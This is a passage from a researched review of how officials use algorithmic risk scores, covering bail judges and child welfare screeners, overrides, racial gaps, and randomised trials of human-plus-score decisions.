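Research on bail in the United States offers further evidence. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must first pay money. Risk scores estimate how likely a released defendant is to miss court or be arrested again.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online and asked each to estimate this risk for 25 real past defendants. Everyone saw the defendant's age, race, gender, alleged offence and record, and a random group also saw a score computed without race or gender. Because both groups judged the same defendants, the researchers could approximate the weight of advice. They used the average estimate from people without the score as the starting point.

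When the score was higher than that starting point, its weight was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it was lower, the weight was about 0.6 for both. The practical difference was small, with high scores raising estimates by an average of 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants. Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30% compared with 22%), but race had no significant link with these departures once the researchers accounted for defendants' records and other details. Participants seem to have reacted to previous arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants, even though the score had already counted them. Counting them twice would disadvantage Black defendants even if participants held no stereotypes.

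*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (NeurIPS) reports that people who saw scores in this line of research also became more averse to risk. Green and Chen (2020) explain in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that this could be a problem because many public decisions have to balance risk against other values, so a score could improve officials' predictions and still make their decisions worse. Judges, for example, also have to consider the liberty of people who have not been convicted.

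Kentucky provides evidence about judges, who did not take part in these experiments. Its pretrial tool gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24, but judges heard only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 and above) (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the calculation of risk stayed the same.

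In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) finds that the share of these defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by about half. The recommendation was not the only change, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. After adjusting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. The likely reason is that a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime.

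In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) also compared the effect by race. The change increased lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, Black and white defendants with the same score received similar treatment. The later version leaves out this analysis.

Most of the gap came from differences between judges, although the pattern looks like selective adherence. Black people made up fewer than 5% of defendants in over half of Kentucky's counties and more than 30% in a few. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less, for defendants of either race. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial gap shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A defendant loses out either way, but training judges to notice their own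 stereotypes would do little about a gap that arises because judges in some counties ignore the recommendation for everyone.

This finding also weakens an argument in the Dutch paper. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same reform as evidence that judges accepted low scores for white defendants but overrode similar scores for Black defendants. According to Albright, Stevenson also found that the change in racial disparities disappeared once she accounted for differences between courts.

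### From a survey to a real office

An official who wanted to reassure the public might use the Dutch experiments to argue as follows:

1. With contrary evidence in view, participants followed an algorithm no more than a human expert.
2. People who follow an algorithm no more than an expert do not rely on it too much.
3. The participants resemble the officials who use scores.
4. Officials at work see contrary evidence as clearly as the participants did.
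5. Officials treat advice on real cases, day after day, as they would in one hypothetical case.
6. Therefore, officials will usually reject wrong advice from a score.

The first premise is well supported, with consistent results from three studies of 2,854 people. The second is false as a general rule, because people can rely too much on both algorithms and experts. That is less of a worry here because only a small share of people followed either source. Study 3 gives the third premise some support, but its participants came from ministries, municipalities, water boards, defence and the police, and many may never have used a score.

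The fifth premise is doubtful. Participants made one choice, with no consequences, about a score they had never seen before. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves warn that officials may defer more after long experience with a system that performs well. Officials also have to answer for their mistakes, and the score in the experiment came with no explicit recommendation that they could blame for a mistake. *Man and Machine*, a 2026 review of research on courts, concludes that decision aids have had little or no effect on bail and sentencing decisions. But Kentucky's judges changed their decisions substantially when the law recommended a specific action.

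The fourth premise is the weakest. The Dutch participants had the written evaluation beside the score, but an official may have to look for contrary evidence in ten-year-old case notes or make another phone call to get it. Skitka's students made many errors when they had to check the instruments themselves, but showed no bias towards the computer when they read both sources together. Having to seek out the evidence is therefore probably the main cause of automation bias, and the Dutch design leaves it out. A better test would put the written evaluation behind a link and record whether people open it less often once they have seen a score. The same test would suit language models, because people can accept their answers without looking for evidence.

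The parallel argument about selective adherence is weak because it is unclear whether study 2 found that people used advice differently for different groups. Patterns also differ across real offices. Judges in Kentucky let white defendants benefit more from a recommendation, while child welfare screeners in one American county made decisions with a smaller racial disparity than their score alone would have produced.

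## When child welfare screeners override a risk score

An override is a decision that departs from what a decision aid recommends or implies. In Allegheny County, staff can override a score without approval if it triggers no protocol. They need a supervisor's approval to close a report under the high-risk protocol, but not to investigate one under the low-risk protocol (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, July 2026). The rules therefore make it easier to override the tool to investigate a family than to leave one alone.

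Overrides are hard to define when the tool gives only a number. A score of 19 suggests an investigation, but a score of 12 doesn't recommend anything, so researchers have to pick a cut-off. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) treated scores of 15 or more as advice to investigate, because the display labelled them "high risk" and because that cut-off would have produced roughly as many investigations as the county opened. A different cut-off would change the number of overrides counted, even though the screeners' decisions were the same.

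Overrides of the high-risk default are easier to count, and they are common. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that in the tool's early years, when the high-risk label read "mandatory screen-in", staff investigated only 66% of the cases that displayed it. Cheng and colleagues report a lower override rate, with supervisors screening out 21% of the children with this label, but they used scores the county recalculated later.

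### What would make an override a good one

A screener can have three good reasons to override a score. They may have information that the tool lacks, such as a caller's description of a burn. They may be deciding something other than what the score predicts, such as whether to investigate a high-scoring family that a neighbour reported only because of a dirty coat. Or they may correctly suspect that the score is wrong, perhaps because the tool counted a father who has no contact with the child.

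Different reasons for overriding a score would show up differently in the records. If screeners have useful private information, the high-scoring families they choose not to investigate should turn out safer than other families with the same score. If they correctly suspect errors, they should override wrong scores more often than right ones. If they are pursuing a different aim from the score's, that is harder to detect from recorded outcomes. The freedom to override also allows bad overrides, because a screener can act on prejudice, fatigue or one vivid detail.

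### When the screen showed the wrong score

From the tool's launch in August 2016 until December 2017, a technical fault made some of its scores wrong. The software that fetched a family's records sometimes returned a zero when the true figure was higher, so the tool could score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. The county later calculated the correct scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared them with the scores staff had seen to look for errors that staff had corrected.

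Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova extended the analysis in a 2022 follow-up, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Their data cover 10,946 referrals in which staff had a choice. The score shown was correct in 2,458 of them (22%), too low in 5,836 (53%) and too high in 2,652 (24%). Most errors were small, and only about 10% of cases were off by more than five points. A family's records can also change between the call and the recalculation, so some mismatches did not come from the fault. That may be why Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the fault as affecting only a small fraction of referrals.

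Based on the recalculated scores, the fault hid the "mandatory screen-in" label on 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have displayed it. It made the label appear by mistake on only 41 others.

Staff took the tool into account but also used their own judgment. After its launch, they investigated 77% of the referrals that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 65% before, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. Among cases that displayed a score between 11 and 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one shown and about 30% of the rest. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. When a referral should have displayed the mandatory label, staff investigated it about equally often whether or not the label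 appeared.

The results show that staff used evidence other than the score, but they do not show that anyone suspected the tool was malfunctioning. Screeners had heard the call and could still open the correct records in the county's data system. A screener who read the file and paid little attention to the score would have produced the same pattern as one who saw a 12 and thought it looked too low.

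The comparison is also not a true experiment, because the errors were not random. A false zero lowers a family's score only if the true figure is above zero, so families with long records were probably more likely to get a score that was too low. Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals with the same correct score and found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the screen had shown too low a score. If staff had only corrected the error, the odds would have been equal. These families were probably in more trouble than the correct score implied, since the odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high for them. The low scores may still have discouraged some investigations, but nobody knows how many of these families staff would have investigated if the screen had shown the correct score.

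The evidence is weaker for the opposite error, in which the tool wrongly told staff to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff investigated 57% of the cases that displayed the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases that displayed it. This was their most direct evidence that people override wrong advice more often than right advice. But if the 57% is based on about as few referrals as the follow-up, which had 41, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%, so the difference may be due to chance.

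In the follow-up, however, a mistaken label and an inflated score together raised the odds of an investigation by a factor of about 2.4, compared with similar referrals that had neither error. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a hint of automation bias, though it missed their strict significance threshold (p = 0.02 against a threshold of 0.01). In the terms aviation psychologists introduced, Allegheny's staff largely avoided errors of omission but may have made some errors of commission when the software set the default and a supervisor had to approve any departure from it.

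De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff did so well with scores that were too low. Staff could see the underlying records, and many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The second reason will matter less as those staff leave. In 2021, researchers interviewed nine screeners at the office, and at least four had never done the job without the score.

### Two claims about the racial gap

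Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with those based on the score alone. In their data, using the score alone would have led to investigations for 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who used the score investigated 62% and 53%, respectively, a gap of 9 points.

Just before Cheng and colleagues presented the paper in 2022, the county told them that some of their data contained errors and sent a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated all the analyses on the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The racial gap was 17.9 points for the score alone and 7.1 points for staff with the score, so the main result held.

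Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether the existing racial gap in investigations changed after the tool was introduced. They compared almost 80,000 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects. Chouldechova, who worked on both studies of the fault, had earlier written a paper about the tool with Vaithianathan.

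The two studies use different baselines, so their findings can both be right, even though one could be read as praise for the staff and the other as praise for the software. The table compares the gaps in percentage points.

| Analysis | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 9.0 | 20 |
| Stapleton and colleagues (corrected data) | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
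| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | not estimated |

The rows are not strictly comparable with each other, because the first two count children, the others count referrals, and the periods differ. Within rows, though, staff with the tool produced a smaller gap than the score alone would have, and a gap no larger than staff had produced before.

An invented example shows how staff who see a risk score can produce a smaller racial gap in investigations than either the score or the staff would alone. Suppose 70 of 100 Black families and 50 of 100 white families have high scores. If every high-scoring family is investigated automatically, the gap is 20 points. Without the score, suppose staff investigate 60% of the high-scoring Black families and 40% of the other Black families, but only 50% and 30% of the corresponding white families. They investigate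 54 Black families and 40 white ones, a gap of 14 points. Now suppose staff see the score and treat families with similar scores alike, investigating 70% of high-scoring families and 30% of the rest, whatever their race. They investigate 58 Black families and 50 white ones, a gap of 8 points.

Following the score alone produces a large racial gap because Black families more often have high scores. Staff working without the tool treat families with similar scores differently, which also creates a gap. When staff use the tool, they treat similar families more alike but still override some scores, so both sources of the gap shrink.

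But Cheng and colleagues credit overrides for narrowing the gap, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the high-risk protocol, which makes overrides harder. Rittenhouse's team found the largest change among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or about 65%. Investigations also rose in this group, so they must have risen more for white families. If that is right, the tool narrowed the gap there mainly by sending more high-scoring white families for investigation.

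That explanation does not fit easily with the studies of the fault. During its first 17 months, the tool failed to display the label on most referrals that qualified for it, and staff investigated those referrals as often as the ones with the label. Yet Rittenhouse and colleagues find that the gap fell sharply in 2016, the year the tool arrived, and then partly returned, although it stayed lower among high-scoring referrals. High scores may have changed decisions even without the label. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in another county, found that access to a score narrowed the racial gap among low-risk children, so a score may be able to narrow the gap without a default.

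Researchers also disagree about whether the existing gap narrowed at all. Fogliato and colleagues used the same baseline as Rittenhouse and colleagues, the decisions staff made before the tool, and found no change. But their data begin in 2015, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the gap happened to be unusually small in the quarter just before the launch, so a short baseline would make any improvement look smaller. In the data Fogliato and colleagues used, investigations of the highest-scoring referrals also rose somewhat less for Black children, but the estimate was too uncertain to count as a finding. The study by Rittenhouse and colleagues covers a longer period and is therefore better evidence that the gap narrowed, even though two of its authors have an interest in the result. An independent team should repeat it, and can ask the county for the data.

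Rittenhouse and colleagues correctly object that Cheng's comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the score to decide alone. The comparison is still useful because critics of the tool worry that an agency short of money might one day automate the decision, and Cheng and colleagues estimate what that would do.

A better objection is that a smaller racial gap does not prove good judgment. If staff tossed a coin for every referral, the gap would disappear, but children at high risk would be no more likely to be investigated than children at low risk. Staff who depart from the score for reasons unrelated to race will shrink its racial gap whether those reasons are good or bad. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the score more readily for one racial group than for the other. At any given score, staff were more likely to investigate a referral involving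 a Black child, both before and after the tool arrived. The overrides therefore narrowed the score's gap without being aimed at it, and some unequal treatment remained.

### The reasons staff give

Records show that staff depart from scores but not why they do. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours in the Allegheny office in the summer of 2021 for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They watched staff take calls and make decisions, and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors.

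Some of the reasons screeners gave concerned private information. Earlier referrals raise a family's score, but screeners thought some families had long histories because separated parents kept reporting each other, or because a caller had misunderstood another culture's way of raising children. One screener judged a parent's old criminal record irrelevant because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years. Private information could also be a reason to investigate. One family had a low score, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child, and the tool had no data on the visit.

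Screeners also overrode scores they suspected were wrong. One described a high score that seemed to result from including the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Supervisors said they looked first at the allegation and at whether the children were safe now, while the score estimates risk over two years. Cheng and colleagues, who studied the same office, conclude that staff shouldn't be graded on the outcome the score predicts, because their decisions have a different aim.

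These reasons are sensible, but the interviews cannot show how often they were correct. That would require checking what happened to the families afterwards. A parent who reports an ex-partner out of spite may also be telling the truth, and a screener who has heard many such calls may dismiss one too quickly.

The county also deliberately told staff little about how the score worked, because the tool's designers feared that staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. To learn how the tool behaved, screeners bet on what the next score would be, discussed surprising ones with colleagues, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. They became fairly good at predicting scores but were still often surprised. Their limited understanding makes it harder to recognise a wrong score, because a score can look strange either when the tool has made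 a mistake or when the screener misunderstands the tool.

### What teams said when the score appeared

People who explain their decisions to a researcher may give tidier reasons than they had at the time. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* by analysing word-for-word transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. None of the researchers helped develop the county's tool.

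In Douglas County, teams of caseworkers decide which reports to investigate. The transcripts cover 207 reports discussed in 41 meetings. The county had randomly assigned some of the teams to see a risk score, which, like Allegheny's, ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would be placed in foster care within two years. Those teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and reached a view before opening the score. They were then supposed to factor it into the final decision.

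Teams welcomed scores that supported their decisions, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a team questioned one. Teams paid more attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. The screen also showed what share of children with each score later entered foster care, which could have helped, but the teams discussed only the score.

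Teams engaged most with a score when they disagreed with it, usually to explain why it was wrong. They said the tool gave too much weight to old events or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context that they had. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Many of these objections were reasonable, since the tool did not use the details of the new report.

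But some of the explanations were wrong. Caseworkers expected parents' arrests to raise scores, and one explained a score that was probably low by noting that the only item in the history was a drink-driving charge. The Douglas County tool did not use parents' criminal records. These mistakes, along with the teams' uncritical acceptance of scores they agreed with, suggest that the teams often chose whatever explanation let them keep their decision. An override based on a false belief about the tool can still be right, but only by luck or for some other reason.

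Scores changed the outcome in just two cases, both towards more intervention. One team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered. Another team had decided to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation. In another meeting, caseworkers worried that the score might lead a supervisor to reverse their decision to close a report.

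A statistical test also found no link between scores and decisions, but given its margin of error, a score ten points higher could still have raised the odds of an investigation by as much as 80%. The transcripts are better evidence that the scores rarely changed minds, at least in this county and soon after the tool was introduced.

In the transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool, such as refusing to open the score or arguing that software had no place in the work. Caseworkers made a game of guessing the scores, and when a report arrived too late in the day to get one, they speculated about what it would have been. A manager who saw only how rarely the scores influenced decisions might conclude that staff were hostile to the tool and try to persuade them of its value. Judging by the transcripts, more practical remedies would include explaining which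 data the tool uses and what a middling score means.

The order probably matters too, because a team that agrees on a decision before seeing the score already has a position to defend. But deciding first also protects people from adopting the score before they have thought about the case, so an agency that showed the score first to increase the tool's influence might get more errors of commission.

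### Bail judges as a test of the favourable view

The Allegheny studies give a mostly favourable picture of overrides, but research on judges is less encouraging. Fogliato and colleagues describe an earlier study from Maryland, where human calculation errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low, they partly followed it and became more lenient.

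In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations predicted pretrial misconduct better than the algorithm did. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seem to have made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to striking events.

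Screeners may have better grounds than judges for overriding a score. They speak to the caller and can ask questions, while a judge at a bail hearing may have little beyond the file. Screeners also have a stronger case that their aim differs from what the score predicts, because bail scores predict misconduct before trial, which is close to what a judge has to assess.

But nobody has shown that Allegheny's overrides would pass the test that most of the judges failed. The studies of the fault compare groups of referrals and do not check how individual overrides turned out. Cheng and colleagues compared overall accuracy. They counted an investigation as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the family again within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. In their first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children, and staff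 using the score were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, staff did better, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the score alone. Stapleton and colleagues now say that no clear conclusion is possible either way, partly because investigations can affect the outcomes.

Averages may also hide large differences between screeners. If a tenth of Allegheny's screeners made excellent overrides and the rest made poor ones, the studies so far might not reveal it. Researchers usually test for such differences by comparing officials who receive similar cases by chance, but Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's screeners do not appear to receive referrals at random. The county does require supervisors to document why they override the high-risk default, so researchers could sort those overrides by reason and see which reasons tend to precede a serious injury or another report. This would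 at least separate overrides based on a specific fact, such as the father being in jail, from those based only on a sense that the score looked too high.

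## Whether workers with a score decide better than either alone

Staff could benefit from a risk score they often override, and could improve on it even if many of their overrides are wrong. Researchers therefore compare staff who have the score with staff who do not, and with the score alone. If staff with the score do better than both, researchers call the result complementarity. Augmentation is a weaker result, in which staff do better with the score than without it. Augmentation is a good reason to give staff the tool, but complementarity matters to an agency that is thinking of automating the decision, because only complementarity shows that staff add something to the tool.

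### What laboratory experiments suggest

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

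Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time in two of them. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

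In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern for generative AI, which includes language models. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and checked small samples of the agents' work. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

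Some experiments find that people and AI together outperform either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help did about 10% better than the best result either achieved alone.

It is unclear from these averages what to expect in child protection. Screeners resemble the people identifying birds because they hear the allegation, which the score leaves out. But they also resemble the people judging hotel reviews, because a score is probably better than they are at predicting which children a court will later remove.

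### A randomised trial with hospital records

The best field evidence comes from *Better Together?*, which reports a trial that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. The paper's February 2026 version covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. An earlier evaluation in Pennsylvania, described in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), did not assign the score at random, so other changes could have affected its results.

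In the Colorado county, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and referred about 30% for investigation. The score worked much like Allegheny County's and relied mostly on the family's earlier contact with child welfare, not on the new allegation. The screen showed workers a 14% chance of removal for a child with a score of 15 and a 48% chance for a child with a score of 20.

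A computer randomly selected which households' scores the teams could see. After someone read the allegation aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool and found either a score or a blank. The team then discussed the report until everyone agreed on a decision. Teams didn't have to consult the score, but they wrote it down for 73% of the children with an available score, and they may sometimes have looked at a score without recording it.

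Each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. A similar trial at another agency, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022), instead assigned the score by team and day, according to Grimon and Mills, so a family reported again went through a new draw. If each draw is a coin toss, seven out of eight families reported three times would have a visible score at least once, which leaves few families for comparison. Covid also disrupted the trial. It found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to show whether children came to less harm, so the lack of a result on harm is not evidence that the score failed.

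Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. They counted visits starting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can send a child to a doctor. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include children whose teams never looked at the score.

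The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% fall in injuries, and the 90% confidence interval around the newer estimate runs from about 2% to 39%. All six kinds of hospital visit that the researchers had chosen in advance became less common, but none of the changes was significant at the 5% level. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had not decided in advance how to combine them, and other reasonable methods gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10.

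The share of children with extremely high harm, the worst 1% on the index, fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. This is the strongest result statistically, but the researchers had not planned the test. They use it to estimate that the tool saved $1.25 million, based on about 20 fewer severely harmed children at $62,500 in public costs each. Building and running the tool for two years cost about $280,000, so it would pay for itself even if the true saving were a quarter of the estimate.

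### How outcomes improved when workers did not follow the score

Seeing the score changed which children teams chose to investigate, but they did not investigate more children overall or more of those with high scores. Without the tool, teams had investigated children at about the same rate whatever their score, and this barely changed when they had it.

Two results support this. When teams closed a case, the children involved had less hospital harm afterwards if the team had been able to see the score. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, though chance could explain it (p is about 0.07). Among children whom the teams sent on for investigation, investigators found injuries in about 11% when the team had the score and 6% when it did not. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder.

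Suppose a team receives reports about ten children who all have a high score of 18. Three of the children are in danger, and the team can investigate only three of the ten. Without seeing the scores, it investigates one child who is in danger and two who are not. When it sees the scores, it investigates two who are in danger and one who is not. Either way, it investigates 30% of the high-scoring children, so a manager who checked only how often decisions matched the score would see no effect.

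A score could help a team choose even between children who have the same score. Grimon and Mills think it saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for what had changed. Of two families with a score of 18, one might already have a caseworker who visits every week, while the other might have been stable for years until a violent relative moved in last month. The second family probably has more to gain from an investigation. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been through an investigation in the previous year.

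The teams' discussion notes offer some support. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings or custody (63% of cases, compared with 59%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also used more words about time, such as "prior" and "new" (69%, compared with 65%), and this difference was significant. Both changes were small, and a program that sorted the notes by topic was only slightly better than chance at identifying which teams had seen a score. What someone typed in the notes also may not be what persuaded the team.

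Almost all of the reduction in harm came from difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This fits the idea that the score helped people think, since they would need less help with simple cases. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly describes complementarity as an exchange of information that can lead to an answer neither side started with.

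In Douglas County, also in Colorado, a similar score changed the outcome of only two discussions, perhaps partly because teams there reached a view before they looked at the score. The teams in the trial saw the score before discussing the case. Nobody has directly compared the two orders.

The explanation also depends on investigations protecting children very well. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, so if teams with the score closed safer cases, they must have investigated children in more danger. Teams closed about 70% of cases, and harm among those children was 0.06 lower with the score. Without intervention, the other 30% would therefore have suffered about 0.14 more harm than the children investigated by teams without the score. Yet harm across all the children was 0.05 lower with the score, so the investigations must have prevented all of this extra harm and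 slightly more. That is possible, but it is a reason to suspect that the true benefit is smaller than the estimate.

Grimon and Mills try to confirm the link by drawing random subgroups of children. On average, each one-unit reduction in harm among closed cases went with a 0.72-unit reduction in harm overall. But closed cases make up about 70% of all cases, so random variation among them would produce a figure close to 0.7 even if better choices had prevented no harm.

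### What the score might have done alone

The trial could not include a group in which the score alone determined whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, even when the family has no history and a low score. It also forbids an investigation when the allegation would not count as abuse or neglect, however high the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone.

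They took the children whose teams did not have the computer's score, ranked them by that score, and assumed that the top 30% would be investigated. They then filled in the outcomes as follows.

| | Score would investigate | Score would close |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Actual outcome | Actual outcome, on the assumption that closing the case would have done no harm |
| Team closed | Actual outcome, minus an assumed benefit from an investigation | Actual outcome |

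The assumption in the top right favours the score, because it treats every investigation the score would have skipped as unnecessary. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of assumed benefits from investigation. Even with the assumption that favours the score, children did better under teams with the score than under the score alone, unless an investigation reduced harm by more than one standard deviation. That would be about twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. But the teams' advantage was always within the margin of error.

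The trial is therefore good evidence of augmentation and weaker evidence of complementarity. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that people with the algorithm would outperform automation. That claim has some support, because the comparison is biased against the teams, so even a tie is a good result for them. Relying on the score alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those groups.

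Grimon and Mills also asked whether teams should have followed the score a little more, such as through a default like Allegheny County's, which sends the highest-scoring families to investigation. Among children with a score of 20 whose cases the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. A default might have helped when teams couldn't see the score, but there was much less to gain when they could. However, this comparison covers few children, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

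### A score for supervisors

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation of a risk score for child welfare investigations in Northampton County, with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, saw the score next to the usual case records. Children at the highest predicted risk then received more services and entered foster care more often, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

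The stage of the decision probably explains much of the difference between this result and the Colorado trial, where high-scoring children were no more likely to face an investigation. A screening team must decide whether a report meets the legal standard for an investigation, which often cannot be determined from the family's history. History matters more when a supervisor decides how much attention and help a family needs. Supervisors may also need a summary more than screeners do. Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification Methodology Report* (2022) describes supervisors struggling to manage many open investigations under staffing pressure, in conditions that make mistakes more likely and more serious.

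Data from other counties are consistent with this explanation. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After counties adopted risk scores, investigators confirmed maltreatment more often among high-risk children, but less often among Black and Hispanic children. No study has tested the explanation directly by trying the same score at both stages in one county.

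The two trials also differ less than they seem to. In Colorado, the fall in hospital harm was largest among the fifth of children with the highest scores. High-risk children may therefore have benefited in both places, in Northampton because they received more intervention and in Colorado because teams seem to have chosen better among them.

The Northampton results are harder to interpret as a gain for children. Services and foster placements are actions by the agency, and a placement can hurt a child who would have been safe at home. The fall in later reports is more encouraging, but extra placements could reduce reports even if supervisors chose the wrong children, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might report.

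### Small effects that faded

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied screening teams in a large western county that introduced a score in December 2021. For technical reasons, the software could show the score to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon. This could have made a good natural experiment, because the time of the meeting, not a worker's choice, determined who saw the score.

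The county's time stamps were unreliable, and for the period before the tool arrived they do not show which teams met in the morning. After it arrived, morning teams sent on 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%. Nobody can tell how much of this gap already existed, because the earlier records don't separate the two groups. The researchers adjust for the supervisor, the date, the type of allegation and other details, but this can't fully replace the missing comparison.

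The paper's text and its regression tables are also inconsistent in places. According to the abstract, access to the score moved some cases to an informal assessment of the family, which is less intrusive than a formal investigation. The regressions suggest the opposite. The table below sums the coefficients from the regressions with the most adjustments and gives changes in percentage points.

| Predicted risk | Score available: sent on in any form | Score available: formal investigation | Score available: informal assessment | Score used: sent on in any form |
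|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | +1.2 | −4.9 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | +2.5 | −6.5 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | +7.1 | −2.6 | −4.2 |
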